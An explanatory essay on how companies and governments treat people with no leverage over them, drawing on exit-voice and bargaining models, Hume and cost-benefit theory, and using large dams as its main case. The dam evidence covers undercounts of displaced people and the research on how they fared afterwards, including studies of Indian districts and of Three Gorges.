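# How capable organizations treat people who have no leverage over them

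## What leverage is and why its absence might matter

Companies, public agencies, development banks and governments often make decisions that affect people who have no say in them. For example, a power utility floods a valley, or smoke from a smelter drifts over a town where it employs nobody. Some of the people affected can vote the decision-makers out, sue them, stop buying from them or stop working for them. Others can do none of these things, and political scientists, economists, management scholars and philosophers have offered accounts of how organizations treat them. Large dams are the best-documented case, but the accounts are meant to apply far more widely.

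A bakery is enough to introduce the main terms. An *organization* is a company, public agency, development bank or government that acts through rules and offices, so a bakery chain with a head office and a delivery schedule is one, and a man baking bread for his family is not. Its *stakeholders* are all those whose interests its decisions affect, whether or not it deals with them: the bakers, the customers, and also the woman next door whom the delivery trucks wake at four in the morning. *Leverage* is the ability to withhold something an organization needs or to impose a cost on it. A skilled baker has some, because she can quit. The neighbor, if she already buys her bread elsewhere, has none. The noise that reaches her is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. (The smell of fresh bread, if she likes it, is another.)

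A manager who schedules deliveries for four in the morning because the roads are empty then, without considering the woman who sleeps beside the loading bay, shows *indifference*. He gives no weight to the harm, whereas a malicious manager would want it and would pay something to wake her. Because the indifferent manager would pay nothing to let her sleep, he may do her a good deal of harm for a tiny saving, but a small fine might also be enough to stop him.

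### Leaving and complaining

The standard terms for how people respond when an organization treats them badly come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, and voice means staying and pressing for a change. Customers mostly use exit and citizens mostly use voice, but Hirschman argued that each group has both. Sometimes people can do neither, and Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short summary of the book, treats this as a sign of oppression.

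Hirschman was writing about customers, members and citizens, who already have some relationship with the organization. The woman beside the bakery has none. Exit gives a person leverage only if the organization loses something when that person leaves, and the bakery loses nothing if she moves to another street.

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) turned this into a precise condition in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*. Their game starts after a government has taken some benefit, worth 1, from a citizen. She can leave, accept this quietly, or protest at some loss to herself. If she protests, the government either gives the benefit back or ignores her, in which case she decides again whether to leave or stay. Leaving is worth some amount E to her, and staying without the benefit is worth 0. The government gains an amount L if she stays, perhaps because she votes for it or invests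 in the economy.

Suppose protesting lowers the citizen's payoff by 0.2, leaving is worth 0.3 to her (E), and her support is worth 1.5 to the government (L). If the government ignores her protest, she will leave, and it will have only the benefit it took, worth 1. It therefore gives way to keep her support, and she ends up with 0.8. If E falls to −0.1, leaving is worse for her than putting up with the loss, so she will stay whatever happens. The government would get 2.5 by ignoring a protest and 1.5 by giving way, so it would ignore her, and she doesn't protest because she can foresee this. If E stays at 0.3 but L falls to 0.5, the benefit is worth more to the government than her support, so it would again ignore a protest. She leaves without protesting and ends up with 0.3 instead of 0.8. In the model, the government gives way only when both the citizen has a credible threat to leave and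 the government depends on her.

One consequence is that outsiders find silence hard to interpret. A village that raises no objection to a reservoir may be content with it, or may have concluded that nobody will listen. A citizen who cannot leave stays quiet because protest is useless, but very powerful people may be quiet too. The Wallenberg family, which at one time controlled about 40% of the Swedish stock market, had little need to lobby against taxes on invested capital, because Swedish governments knew the capital could go abroad.

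Clark and colleagues' model is probably too pessimistic about people who cannot leave. They leave out the harm that protest does to the government, reasoning that the government suffers it whether or not it then gives way. That is reasonable for a march that is already over, but not for a blockade that ends when the government concedes. A blockade gives people leverage even if none of them can leave. The model also sets aside the problem of how people come to act together, which being trapped may make easier. If a government multiplies the price of water, nobody can stop drinking it and few can buy it elsewhere, so many people have the same reason to protest at the same time. Showing that people lack leverage therefore requires showing that they can neither leave nor organize.

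### What the weaker party can get by bargaining

What each side gets from a bargain can depend on what it would have without the other. For example, two parties might produce 100 together, while alone the stronger would have 40 and the weaker 20. These two amounts are the *disagreement point*, what each party is left with if they reach no agreement. Working together yields 40 more than the combined 60 they would have separately. If they split that gain equally, each adds 20 to what it would have had alone, so the stronger gets 60 and the weaker gets 40.

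Now suppose the stronger party can produce all 100 alone. No deal can make it better off, so it has no self-interested reason to offer anything. The weaker party gets nothing through bargaining, but it may keep its original 20 if the stronger party leaves it alone. If the 20 came from farmland, though, and producing the 100 means flooding that land, then the weaker party's disagreement point drops to zero as well. Property law matters a great deal here, because if the farmer can lawfully refuse to sell, the stronger party again needs his agreement.

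The first two rows of the table show the situations just described, and the later rows add a little leverage. In the third row, the weaker party can delay the project without losing anything, which reduces what the stronger party would have without a deal by 10. In the fourth, the weaker party can do nothing itself, but a lender will withhold money worth 30 to the project unless the two sides agree.

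| Situation | Stronger party without a deal | Weaker party without a deal | Gain from a deal | Result (stronger, weaker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60, 40 |
| Stronger can produce everything and takes the land | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100, 0 |
| Same, but the weaker can cause delay | 90 | 0 | 10 | 95, 5 |
| Same, but a lender will withhold money | 70 | 0 | 30 | 85, 15 |

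The equal split is only an assumption, and a party that can easily wait would probably get more than half. But no splitting rule helps in the second row, because there is no gain to split. The larger assumption is that each party cares only about its own total. If the stronger party cares at all what happens to the weaker one, it may give it something without bargaining.

### Hume's creatures who cannot resist

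The Scottish philosopher David Hume argues in *Of Justice*, a section of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), that the rules of justice exist because they are useful to people living together. By these he mostly means rules about property and promises. He supports this by imagining extreme conditions in which the rules would be useless. If everything were abundant, nobody would think of dividing it up. After a shipwreck, people would seize whatever kept them afloat, and nobody would call it theft.

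Hume imagines a species living among us that can reason but is too weak, in body and mind, ever to resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain what we did to them, and they could hold no property against our will. His reason is that using such power never inconveniences those who have it, so rules to restrain it would serve no purpose.

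Many people will reject Hume's view of what we owe these creatures. If justice is owed to anyone who can be wronged, the helpless have as strong a claim to it as anybody, and arguably a stronger one. But people who reject Hume's view can still take seriously his description of the creatures' position, in which only our compassion and kindness limit what we do to them.

Hume did not think this check very reliable. In the next paragraph he writes that Europeans, tempted by their "great superiority" to think of Indians as creatures of this sort, threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity" in their treatment of them. His wording suggests that Europeans had misjudged the gap, so the Indians may have been only believed to be helpless. He adds that in many nations men had reduced women to something like slavery, although women could commonly win back a share of society's rights through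 persuasion and charm. These are brief eighteenth-century generalizations with no measurements behind them, but they raise the possibility that people stop being kind to those who lose leverage over them. Elsewhere in the section Hume is more hopeful, and describes the boundaries of justice widening as separate societies come to deal with one another. However, both sides gain from those dealings, and the helpless creatures have no such gain to offer.

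### Whom managers notice

Managers may respond to more than force and pity. Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed in 1997 that managers give stakeholders more attention the more they perceive them to have three attributes: power, legitimacy and urgency. Power is the ability to get the organization to do something it otherwise would not do, which is close to what leverage means here. A claim is legitimate if it seems proper by the standards of the surrounding society, and urgent if it matters greatly to the person making it and cannot wait.

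In this scheme, people whose claims are legitimate and urgent, but who have no power, are "dependent" stakeholders. Mitchell, Agle and Wood gave the example of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, after which local residents, along with sea mammals and birds, had to rely on powerful advocates or on the goodwill of the company's managers. Dependent stakeholders get some attention, but less than they would if they were also powerful. This is a milder prediction than that of the exit model, in which a citizen without a usable threat gets nothing from the government.

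Researchers interviewed managers on the organizing committees of two large sporting events and found, as expected, that groups with more of the attributes mattered more to the managers. This is some support, but managers can pay attention to a group without protecting it. Interviewing managers is also a poor way to find people they never noticed.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Public agencies often decide whether to build something by cost-benefit analysis, which adds up everyone's gains and losses in money. The test behind it counts people who have no leverage, but it does not require anyone to compensate them for their losses. *Welfare Economics*, an encyclopedia article, traces the test to an exchange in 1938 and 1939 about Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain. Roy Harrod had argued that the community's gain outweighed the landlords' loss only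 if everyone affected was treated as in some sense equal, and many economists thought they had no business making that assumption. Nicholas Kaldor replied that they did not need it. He proposed that a change is an improvement if the people who gain could more than compensate the people who lose, and he treated whether they should actually do so as a separate question.

The economist David Friedman explains in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics* why the compensation test was attractive. A change that benefits someone and harms nobody, called a Pareto improvement, is easy to approve of. But almost no change that affects many people meets that standard, so a planner who insisted on it could approve almost nothing. The compensation test requires only that some set of payments *would* turn the change into a Pareto improvement.

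A dam that is worth $100 million to a city's electricity customers and costs the people in the valley $30 million passes a cost-benefit test by $70 million. Nobody would be worse off if the customers paid the valley $30 million, but the dam passes by the same margin if they pay nothing. The people in the valley may therefore get nothing even when an official applies the test honestly and counts their loss in full against the project.

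Defenders of the test have a decent reply, which is that a government approves many projects. People who lose from one will gain from others, and over the years nearly everyone may come out ahead. This works if the losses are spread around more or less at random. It works badly if planners prefer sites where opposition is weak, because then the same sort of people will keep losing. (The losers from the repeal of the Corn Laws were landlords, who were hardly short of friends in Parliament.)

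The $30 million is also hard to measure. A family with $500 in savings cannot offer much more than $500 to keep its house, yet it might turn down $20,000 to leave. An analyst will therefore record a much smaller loss by asking what the family would pay to stay than by asking what it would accept to leave. The gap is likely to be wider for poorer families, and whether a project passes can depend on which figure the analyst uses.

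### Where protection could come from

Suppose the utility does give a farmer new land as good as the land it flooded. There are three possible explanations. The farmer may have had leverage of his own, such as a vote in a close district or a title that a court would enforce. Someone else may have applied pressure on his behalf, which is *allied leverage*. Or the utility's staff may have acted on the organization's own values or duties, and would have done the same even if nobody could have made them.

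E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarizes the best-known account of allied leverage across borders, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). Local activists whose own government blocks them turn to international campaign groups. Those groups win over foreign governments or international institutions, which then press whoever is blocking the activists. Keck and Sikkink called this the boomerang. It can give people without leverage a good deal of protection, but they do not control it. The ally has to hear about the case and have some leverage over the organization, and it may lose interest or have different goals from the people it is helping.

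The three explanations are hard to tell apart afterward, because the farmer gets his land under each of them. Duties are especially hard to classify, since a legal duty that the farmer can enforce in court is leverage of his own, while one that only a lender can enforce is allied leverage. Good conduct that appears voluntary is also weak evidence of good values, because the utility may be protecting its reputation with customers or heading off a campaign before it starts. Better evidence would come from cases where one source of protection disappears and the others stay. If the lender pulls out and the utility stops providing new land, the lender was probably the reason the utility had been providing it.

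When protection fails, the cause is also uncertain, and three competing hypotheses could explain it. The first is that the organization has no incentive to avoid the harm. If so, better information alone should change little, but a fine or a lost loan should change a lot. The second is that the staff do not know who lives in the valley or what the land is worth to those people. If so, harm should fall once somebody does a proper survey, even with no penalty attached. The third is that the staff know about the harm and could prevent it cheaply but give it little or no weight. If so, organizations with the same incentives and the same facts should behave differently, depending on who runs them and whether those people see the villagers as people like themselves.

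More than one of these explanations can be true of the same project, and they can affect each other. An organization that will never have to pay for a harm has little reason to spend money measuring it, so its apparent ignorance may result from its incentives.

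## Finding and counting the people a project will harm

An organization can take a harm into account only if somebody has recorded who will suffer it. For a dam, this means surveying the people who live in the valley and along the river. The agency that wants to build the dam often runs the survey, and the results often leave out people who have no leverage over the agency.

### How a low count changes the decision

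Suppose a dam will bring benefits worth $1,000 million and cost $850 million to build. *Resettlement*, which means moving people and trying to restore their living standards, costs another $3 million for every thousand people. If planners count 40,000 people in the valley, resettlement costs $120 million and the dam passes a cost-benefit test by $30 million. If 100,000 people actually live there, resettlement costs $300 million and the dam fails by $150 million. The dam breaks even at 50,000 people, so if the count of 40,000 missed more than one person in five, planners will approve a dam that should have failed.

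Errors of this size are common. The World Commission on Dams, an independent body that reviewed the record of large dams in 2000, found that projects in its survey had resettled 35% more people than planned. In projects that the World Bank funded, the number of people to be resettled was 47% higher than estimated at appraisal. An extra 35% would raise the count in the example from 40,000 to 54,000, and the dam would fail by $12 million.

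The 35% comes from the Commission's Cross-Check Survey. *Cross check survey* (Clarke, 2000) describes a sample of 125 large dams, selected to reflect large dams worldwide. Displacement was reported at 68 of the 123 dams for which the Commission gives an answer. Some of the 35% may reflect population growth during planning rather than counting errors. A population that grows by 2% a year is 22% larger after ten years. But the gap also leaves out anyone the agency never recognized as affected, such as a fisherman, because they are in neither the planned number nor the final one. The Commission considered 35% a lower bound.

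If the benefits were $1,500 million, the dam would pass with either count, but the error would still hurt the people in the valley. A budget of $120 million allows $3,000 each for 40,000 people, but only $1,200 each if there are actually 100,000.

### Drawing the affected area

The first step is to map everywhere the project will do harm. A dam project can displace people who live well above the reservoir, because it also needs canals, powerhouses, roads and power lines, and sometimes a nature reserve to make up for the habitat it floods. At China's Three Gorges Dam, the government relocated everyone in the reservoir area who lived below 175 meters above sea level. A rule based on the waterline is simple and hard to manipulate, but it doesn't cover people displaced by the rest of a project. At India's Sardar Sarovar project, an estimate of 205,000 displaced people left out at least 157,000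 whom the canals displaced.

People downstream are even easier to miss, because they keep their houses and the damage may take years to appear. The Urrá 1 dam in Colombia displaced 12,000 people. According to the World Commission on Dams, it also severely affected more than 60,000 fishermen on the lower Sinú River, where fish numbers collapsed. A count limited to the reservoir area would have missed these fishermen.

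The Commission's guidelines start with the river instead. Specialists first work out how the dam will change the water's flow and quality, and then how those changes will affect fish, pasture and floodplains. They also measure how people use the river now, so they can predict who will lose something. This is slower and less certain than tracing a contour on a map, and an agency in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

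### Deciding which losses count

Surveyors also need a list of the things people can lose. The most widely used list comes from Michael Cernea, who joined the World Bank in 1974 as its first sociologist. His *IRR* divides the process by which displaced people become poor into eight risks. The last column of the table lists what a surveyor could record for each risk before anybody moves.

| Risk | What happens | What to record beforehand |
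|---|---|---|
| Landlessness | People lose the land they farm or trade on | The area and quality of land each household uses, with or without a title |
| Joblessness | Laborers, service workers and artisans lose their work | Who works for whom, for how many days and at what wage |
| Homelessness | People lose their housing, some of them for good | Each dwelling, and what it would cost to build another like it |
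| Marginalization | Families slide down the economic ladder and lose status and confidence | Savings, debts, businesses, and skills that may be useless elsewhere |
| Illness and death | Stress, unsafe water and epidemics make people sick | Death rates, common diseases and sources of drinking water |
| Food insecurity | People eat too little for normal growth and work | What each household eats, in good and bad seasons |
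| Loss of common property | People lose the use of shared forests, pasture and water | What each household takes from them in a year |
| Social disarticulation | Neighbors, relatives and local associations scatter | Who lends to whom, and who helps with children and harvests |

Some of these are much easier to see than others. A surveyor can count houses from the road but has to ask residents about firewood. Cernea notes that planners usually overlook the loss of common property and do not measure the damage from breaking up a community. Koenig (2002), in *Toward local development and mitigating impoverishment in development-induced displacement and resettlement*, adds that many resettlement programs deal only with housing, food and disease, which are visible and fairly easy to treat in the short run. A woman who owns no land, grazes two goats on the village pasture and sells firewood could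 lose nearly her whole livelihood, but a survey of private property would record her hut and not her use of the pasture or the firewood.

Counts also leave out people who lack land titles or residence permits. At four of the dams that the World Commission on Dams studied in detail (Grand Coulee in the United States, Tarbela in Pakistan, Aslantas in Turkey and Tucuruí in Brazil), only people with legal title received compensation for lost land and livelihoods. A fifth of the people displaced by Thailand's Kao Laem dam were Karen, an ethnic minority, and officials considered them ineligible for resettlement because they had no legal residence permits. The lack of documents would also make it hard for these people to sue, so it takes away their leverage as well as their place in the survey.

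The count can change when people gain some leverage. When construction of Thailand's Pak Mun dam began in 1991, officials had counted 241 displaced families. Another 1,459 households had to move before it was finished. The government admitted the damage to fishing only after long protests, and by March 2000 it had paid interim compensation to 6,204 households for livelihoods lost during construction. Surveyors could have found out before 1991 that people along the Mun River fished for a living, so it is hard to attribute the omission to simple ignorance, although officials may have believed that the fish would survive.

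### Taking the census before people leave

A census has to happen early because announcing a project changes who lives in the area. At the Yacyretá dam, on the border between Argentina and Paraguay, landlords evicted their tenants, hoping to collect the tenants' relocation benefits. A census taken after the evictions would miss those tenants. Other people may move in to claim benefits, and Koenig notes that they are often hard to tell apart from long-term residents without titles. An agency worried about newcomers may therefore demand papers, which also excludes families who have farmed the same land by custom for generations. A dated list of every occupant, made before the announcement or on the same day, would protect the tenants and exclude the newcomers.

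Agencies often withhold information about a planned move because they fear that people will resist it. This gives them a reason not to survey those people, since a survey team that asks everyone about land and income is hard to hide.

The same team should record people's incomes, because nobody can later tell whether a family has recovered without knowing where it started. These figures will also be wrong if the survey is late. The World Commission on Dams found that decades can pass between the decision to build a dam and the start of construction, and that affected communities may get little public investment in the meantime. At Yacyretá, shopkeepers stopped giving credit once people heard about the move. If surveyors record incomes just before the flooding, they measure a place that the project has already made poorer, and a promise to restore those incomes becomes easier to keep. Asking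 about earlier years would help, though people don't remember their earnings very reliably.

Surveyors also need to record a farmer's fields as well as the income from them, because a farmer who loses a field loses every later crop as well as this year's. They should record individuals as well as households. At the Kariba dam in Zambia, many household heads collected compensation on behalf of their wives and children and spent it on themselves.

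### Having someone else repeat the count

The last step is a recount by someone who doesn't need the project to go ahead. The best evidence that this matters is *Resettlement lies* (2018), which collected up to 43 published resettlement figures for each of 29 large dams. The figures from the planning and design phase were the lowest, and a project's advocates gave lower figures than its opponents.

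Low planning figures do not prove that anyone had a motive to undercount, because carelessness can also produce low counts. It is much easier to overlook a family than to invent one. The difference between advocates' and opponents' counts is better evidence of a motive, since both sides could have looked at the same valley, but it does not show which side was right. Opponents have a reason to exaggerate, and they may also count people downstream whom the agency's definition of who is affected excludes.

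The figures differed more in hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features, than in either democracies or autocracies. Agreement in a democracy may mean that critics have checked the official number, but in an autocracy it may mean that nobody dares publish another one. An uncontested figure is therefore weak evidence of an accurate count.

The Three Gorges dam is a useful test because an outside researcher could check the official count of displaced people without the builder's records. In 1992 China's legislature approved the dam on the basis that 725,500 people would move. When the official resettlement program ended in 2010, the government put the number at 1.4 million, nearly twice as many. *Within but Without* (Zhang, 2018) estimates that the flooding displaced 1.5 to 1.9 million.

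Zhang used satellite data to find the counties that the reservoir partly flooded, and census records to count how many people moved out of their homes there each year. She compared these counties with unflooded ones in the same two provinces, taking 1995 as the starting point. Between 1996 and 2005, the flooded counties had 998,556 more migrants than expected from the comparison. Most of them moved within their own county, so a count of people crossing county lines would have missed them.

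This estimate is less exact than it looks. Zhang's census data came from samples of roughly 1% of the population for 2000 and 0.15% for 2005, and the method assumes that both groups of counties would have followed the same trend without the dam. Relocation also continued until 2010, so the range of 1.5 to 1.9 million extrapolates beyond the years she could observe. The low end is only 7% above the official count, and the high end is 36% above it. The government's final number may not have been far off, but lawmakers had voted on the basis of its first number.

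Neither number includes people who stayed and lost their jobs. Zhang found that manufacturing employment fell sharply in the flooded counties, even among residents who had never moved.

Smaller projects have the same problem. China's Manwan Dam displaced 7,260 people, twice the official estimate, according to the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre's *Case Study Series* (2017).

### Where the figure of 40 to 80 million comes from

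Almost everyone who writes about dams repeats that they have displaced 40 to 80 million people worldwide. The figure comes from the World Commission on Dams, whose chapter on displacement cites no source for the range itself. It does cite sources for two large parts of it. Official Chinese statistics gave 10.2 million people displaced between 1950 and 1990, and a 1997 study put India's total at 16 to 38 million. Together these come to roughly 26 to 48 million, which would leave 14 to 32 million for the rest of the world. (The Commission gives the upper total for the two countries as 58 million, about 10 million more than its own figures add up to, and does not explain the difference.)

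Neither part is very reliable. The high estimate for India is more than double the low one, and the gap between them accounts for over half the width of the global range. For China, the Commission used the official total, although independent sources put the number at 10 million in the Yangtze Valley alone. The Commission called these figures "at best only estimates". It first wrote that the global total "could range" from 40 to 80 million, but 25 pages later, in its list of findings, it stated the range as a fact. By 2017 the IDMC was giving the top of the range, 80 million, as its estimate.

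The Commission's range may well be the best estimate anyone has made, as an opinion piece in HuffPost says, but its margin of error is unknown, so it is better to read it as "tens of millions." It covers only people who had to move, so it leaves out those who lost fishing or farmland downstream. The Commission's country figures also leave out people displaced by canals and other works, and they stop before Three Gorges.

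A better total would require records from individual projects, which even large lenders have often not kept. In 2009 the World Bank had displacement figures for only 204 of its 747 active projects involving resettlement, according to River Resource Hub's *Dammed, Displaced and Forgotten*. Those 204 projects alone had displaced or otherwise affected an estimated 3 million people.

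## Checking whether displaced people ended up worse off: the record of large dams

Whether people displaced by a dam appear worse off depends heavily on what their later income is compared with. Suppose a family earned 100 before a dam, 60 in the year after it moved and 120 eight years later, while similar families elsewhere went from 100 to 180. The family's income has doubled since the year after the move and is a fifth higher than before the dam, but it is a third lower than it would probably have been without the dam. Researchers have made all three comparisons, which accounts for some of the disagreement about whether resettlement works.

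### Scudder's survey of fifty dams

The best-known survey of outcomes compared resettlement at 50 large dams. The anthropologist Thayer Scudder and John Gay conducted it for *The Future of Large Dams* (2005). Scudder had begun his career in 1956 by studying the 57,000 Tonga people displaced by the Kariba dam. One of the two authors coded all the cases, judging whether displaced people's living standards had improved, recovered or fallen at each dam.

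The evidence was sufficient to judge 44 of the 50 cases. Living standards improved in 3 of them, returned to their earlier level in 5 and worsened in 36, or 82%. If all six unjudged cases had turned out well, the share that worsened would still be 72%.

The sample was not random, so these percentages may not apply to the world's other 45,000 or so large dams. A dam could be judged only if somebody had written about its resettlement in some detail. This could make the record look too bad, because researchers may be drawn to disasters, or too good, because they tend to work where a foreign lender pays for studies and insists on a resettlement plan, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

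Relying on one coder is a more serious weakness. A second person reading the same accounts might have called some of the 36 failures recoveries, and readers can't tell from the survey how many. Scudder also came to oppose dams, which could have led him to judge them too harshly, but his views changed gradually. According to International Rivers' *Large Dams Just Aren't Worth the Cost*, he started out in favor of dams and hoped for most of his career that the good ones would justify themselves. By the age of 84, he had concluded that they were not worth their cost. He was about 75 when the survey came out, so he may have been partway through changing his mind.

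If five or even ten of the 44 cases were judged differently, most would still count as failures. The survey is therefore decent evidence that resettlement usually went badly at the dams people had studied. It is much weaker evidence of how badly, because each dam gets a single code, which doesn't distinguish a village that lost a little income from one that went hungry.

### Whether dams make their own districts poorer

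It is hard to tell from case studies what would have happened without the dam. Esther Duflo and Rohini Pande tried to estimate this for India, where the number of large dams rose from 882 in 1971 to 3,364 in 1999. More than 90% of India's large dams are for irrigation. Canals carry the water to farms downstream, while the reservoir floods land upstream, so the people who gain mostly live in different places from those who lose.

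Duflo and Pande, in *Dams* (2007), could not simply compare places with and without dams. Gujarat and Maharashtra have built many dams and are also among India's richer states, so wealth that had other causes would have looked like an effect of the dams.

They used the slope of rivers instead. Irrigation dams work best on gently sloping rivers, because water will not flow into canals on flat ground and will erode them on steep ground. (Very steep rivers suit hydroelectric dams.) Districts with gently sloping rivers therefore tend to get more dams than others in the same state, for reasons that should have little to do with how their poor are faring.

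Duflo and Pande first predicted how many dams each state would have in a given year by multiplying the national total by the state's share of dams in 1970. A state with 20% of the dams in 1970 would be expected to have 600 once India had 3,000. Next they used river slopes to predict how the state would distribute those dams among its districts. Finally they checked whether poverty rose or fell with the predicted number of dams, which excludes dams that politicians placed in a district for other reasons. Economists call a variable used this way an *instrument*. The method gives the right answer only if river slopes affect poverty solely through dams, once the other variables in the calculation are held constant.

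The main equation, leaving out the controls, was

change in poverty = *a* × (dams in the district) + *b* × (dams just upstream of it),

where poverty is the percentage of rural households below the official poverty line. The estimate of *a* was 0.77 and the estimate of *b* was −0.15. Each dam thus raised poverty by 0.77 percentage points in its own district and lowered it by 0.15 points in each district downstream. A dam had 1.75 downstream districts on average, so the reductions there came to about 0.26 points, a third of the increase at the dam.

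Between 1973 and 1999 the average district gained five dams of its own and ten upstream. Each of its own dams would have raised its poverty rate by 0.77 points and each upstream dam would have lowered it by 0.15, for a net increase of 2.35 points. Rural poverty fell by 23 points over the period, so in this estimate it would have fallen about a tenth further without the dams.

Farming followed a similar pattern. Each dam raised crop production by 0.34% in a downstream district and protected it somewhat against dry years. In the dam's own district, production did not change significantly but became more sensitive to rainfall. One likely reason is that officials restrict how much water people upstream can take in dry years in order to fill the reservoir.

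The district figures cannot separate displaced people from those who kept their homes, so they don't show how much of the 0.77-point increase came from displacement. The average district had about 1.5 million people, so 0.77 points is at most 11,500 of them. Estimates of how many people an average Indian dam displaced run from 13,000 to 31,340, which makes an increase of this size plausible as an effect of displacement. But many displaced people were already poor and could not add to the poverty count, so some of the increase, if it is real, must have fallen on people who kept their homes.

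The downstream gains could in principle have paid for the upstream losses, which is all the compensation test requires, but the state never collected those gains. Indian farmers paid so little for canal water that the charges often did not cover the canals' upkeep. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru had acknowledged this kind of bargain in 1948, when he told people displaced by the Hirakud dam, "If you are to suffer, you should suffer in the interest of the country." The suffering was spread unevenly. *Dams* (Duflo and Pande, 2005), an earlier version of the study, cites official figures for 34 dams at which members of the Scheduled Tribes, India's officially recognized indigenous groups, made up 47% of the displaced, though they were 8% of the country's population.

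The poverty result is itself fragile. Duflo and Pande had poverty figures for only five years, and in two of those years the figures covered groups of neighboring districts. When they allowed poverty to follow a different trend in places suited to dams, the estimate for a dam's own district dropped from 0.77 to 0.25. The margin of error then ran from roughly −1.25 to 1.75, which includes both a substantial fall in poverty and a very large rise.

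### A reanalysis with better maps

Richard Palmer-Jones, a development economist, found a more basic problem, which was that the river slopes were wrong. In *What should we say of Dams who mainly 'metrics' mastered?* (2022), he points out that the error is visible in the published map, where neighboring districts in the Himalayas have wildly different average slopes. He rebuilt the slopes from the same elevation data and got a far smoother pattern. Somebody most likely attached the figures to the wrong districts while merging files. Some of the affected districts lie along the Narmada River, which has many dams.

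He had other objections. Duflo and Pande counted a small dam and a huge one equally, although 1% of India's dams hold about 60% of the usable water. They classed whole districts as upstream or downstream of one another, but many districts straddle two or more river basins, and in at least one case they had the direction backward. River slopes may fail as an instrument even when measured correctly, because Indian districts with steep rivers tend to have worse roads and less electricity, which affect poverty with or without a dam.

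Palmer-Jones then ran his own analysis, measuring farm output from satellite images of vegetation and weighting each dam by its capacity, its distance from irrigated land and the area of that land. He found higher output in districts with irrigated land below a dam and no detectable change in the dam's own district. He did not use an instrumental variable, and he makes no strong claim about cause.

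Duflo and Pande's findings on farming differ less from Palmer-Jones's than the tone of his reanalysis suggests. Both studies found gains downstream and no significant change near the dam, although the downstream gain falls just short of the usual standard of significance when Palmer-Jones controls for soil type.

His null result near the dam is not very reassuring, however. The standard error was more than twenty times the estimate, so the data are compatible with large losses as well as large gains. His preferred measure also gives a dam a score of zero in its own district if no irrigated land there is connected to the dam. The local measure therefore leaves out dams that flood a valley and send all their water elsewhere, which should do the most local harm. A simpler measure that used only capacity and distance avoided this problem and gave a slightly negative estimate, again far from significant.

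He did not retest poverty, so nobody has shown that the increase of 0.77 points is false. But it came from an instrument that contained wrong numbers, and Palmer-Jones could not reproduce most of the original tables. The figure is therefore not an established effect of dams. Neither is the 2005 version's estimate that the average dam earned a return of only about 1%, which Duflo and Pande left out of the published article. For India, there is good reason to think that irrigation dams help farmers downstream, but there is no reliable national estimate of how they affect people nearby.

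### Resettled families who own more than their old neighbors

Some displaced people have clearly done well in material terms. The most striking evidence comes from the Sardar Sarovar dam in Gujarat, India, long a symbol of failed resettlement. *Are Resettled Oustees from the Sardar Sarovar Dam Project Better off Today* (Aiyar and Kaushal, 2018) compared 401 households that the state had resettled, mostly in the 1980s and early 1990s, with 401 households that had been allowed to stay on higher ground in villages the reservoir only partly covered.

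The table shows some of what they found in 2017. The last two columns cover only households where the person interviewed could read.

| | All: resettled | All: stayed | Literate: resettled | Literate: stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a mobile phone | 88% | 59% | 92% | 80% |
| Has a motorbike or scooter | 61% | 31% | 64% | 69% |
| Has a color television | 39% | 23% | 48% | 58% |
| Has a refrigerator | 16% | 14% | 19% | 40% |
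| Lives in a mud or thatch house | 27% | 65% | 27% | 44% |
| Has electricity | 95% | 71% | 96% | 90% |
| Can get to a school | 99% | 51% | 100% | 94% |

Overall, the resettled households were much better off than those that had stayed. They were also more likely to farm their own land, and only 4% of them worked mainly as farm laborers or marginal farmers, compared with 23% of the others. Most of the resettled families in the survey had kept their new fields, although critics had predicted that resettled tribal families would fall into debt and lose theirs to moneylenders.

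Among literate households, however, those who stayed were more likely than the resettled to own a color television and twice as likely to own a refrigerator. This matters because 59% of the resettled respondents could read, compared with 31% of those who stayed. Literacy is a benefit of resettlement if people learned to read in schools that came with the move, but if the resettled families were already better educated, part of their lead has nothing to do with the move. Aiyar and Kaushal found similar gaps overall after adjusting for age and literacy, but they could not tell which explanation was right because they had no survey from before the dam.

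The comparison calls for caution for two other reasons. The reservoir also reached the villages of the families who stayed and may have cut them off from roads, fields or neighbors, so they do not show what life would have been like without the dam. The resettled sample came from the resettlement agency's own list, in 25 of the larger villages, so it probably includes few families who had given up and left.

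Gujarat also offered an unusually good deal. The state promised five acres to every man over 18, however much land he had farmed before, even though its forest department regarded most tribal farmland as illegally occupied. People without land titles were therefore eligible, unlike at many other dams. But boys who were under 18 at the cutoff got nothing while their older brothers each got a farm, and this was still the biggest grievance thirty years later. The survey did not cover the roughly 42,000 other displaced families, who came from Maharashtra and Madhya Pradesh, where by most accounts resettlement went worse.

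Despite owning more, 54% of the resettled respondents would have gone back to their old village if they could have had as much land there as before. Aiyar and Kaushal attribute this wish to nostalgia and attachment to ancestral land. Some of it may be more practical, since a list of consumer goods does not include firewood, grazing or the company of relatives. Whatever the reason, a family that would swap its new farm for its old one has not, in its own judgment, been fully compensated. Among the neighbors who had stayed, 53% would have refused the resettlement package and 31% would have accepted it. In villages a little farther from the reservoir, 52% would have accepted it. Activists who claimed that tribal people as a whole wanted to remain in the forest were wrong about many of them.

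*The short-term impacts of development-induced displacement on wealth and subjective well-being*, a study of households displaced in the Brazilian Amazon, concludes that a well-funded compensation program can leave people better off in the short term. People who moved to a town, or far from family and friends, tended to report lower well-being. As in Gujarat, changes in wealth did not always match changes in satisfaction.

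### What happened after Three Gorges

China's Three Gorges dam provides some of the best long-term evidence, because researchers went back to the same people. *Is Land-based Resettlement Still Appropriate for Rural People in China?* (Wilmsen 2018) followed two groups of rural households from 2003, just after the flooding, to 2011. In 2003 resettled people were struggling to meet basic needs. Wilmsen found that by 2011 their incomes and social well-being had risen a great deal, while food security and income equality had improved more modestly. Households had consolidated their land and specialized in particular crops. Among other households around the reservoir, higher incomes were associated with jobs in local businesses, which the government was promoting.

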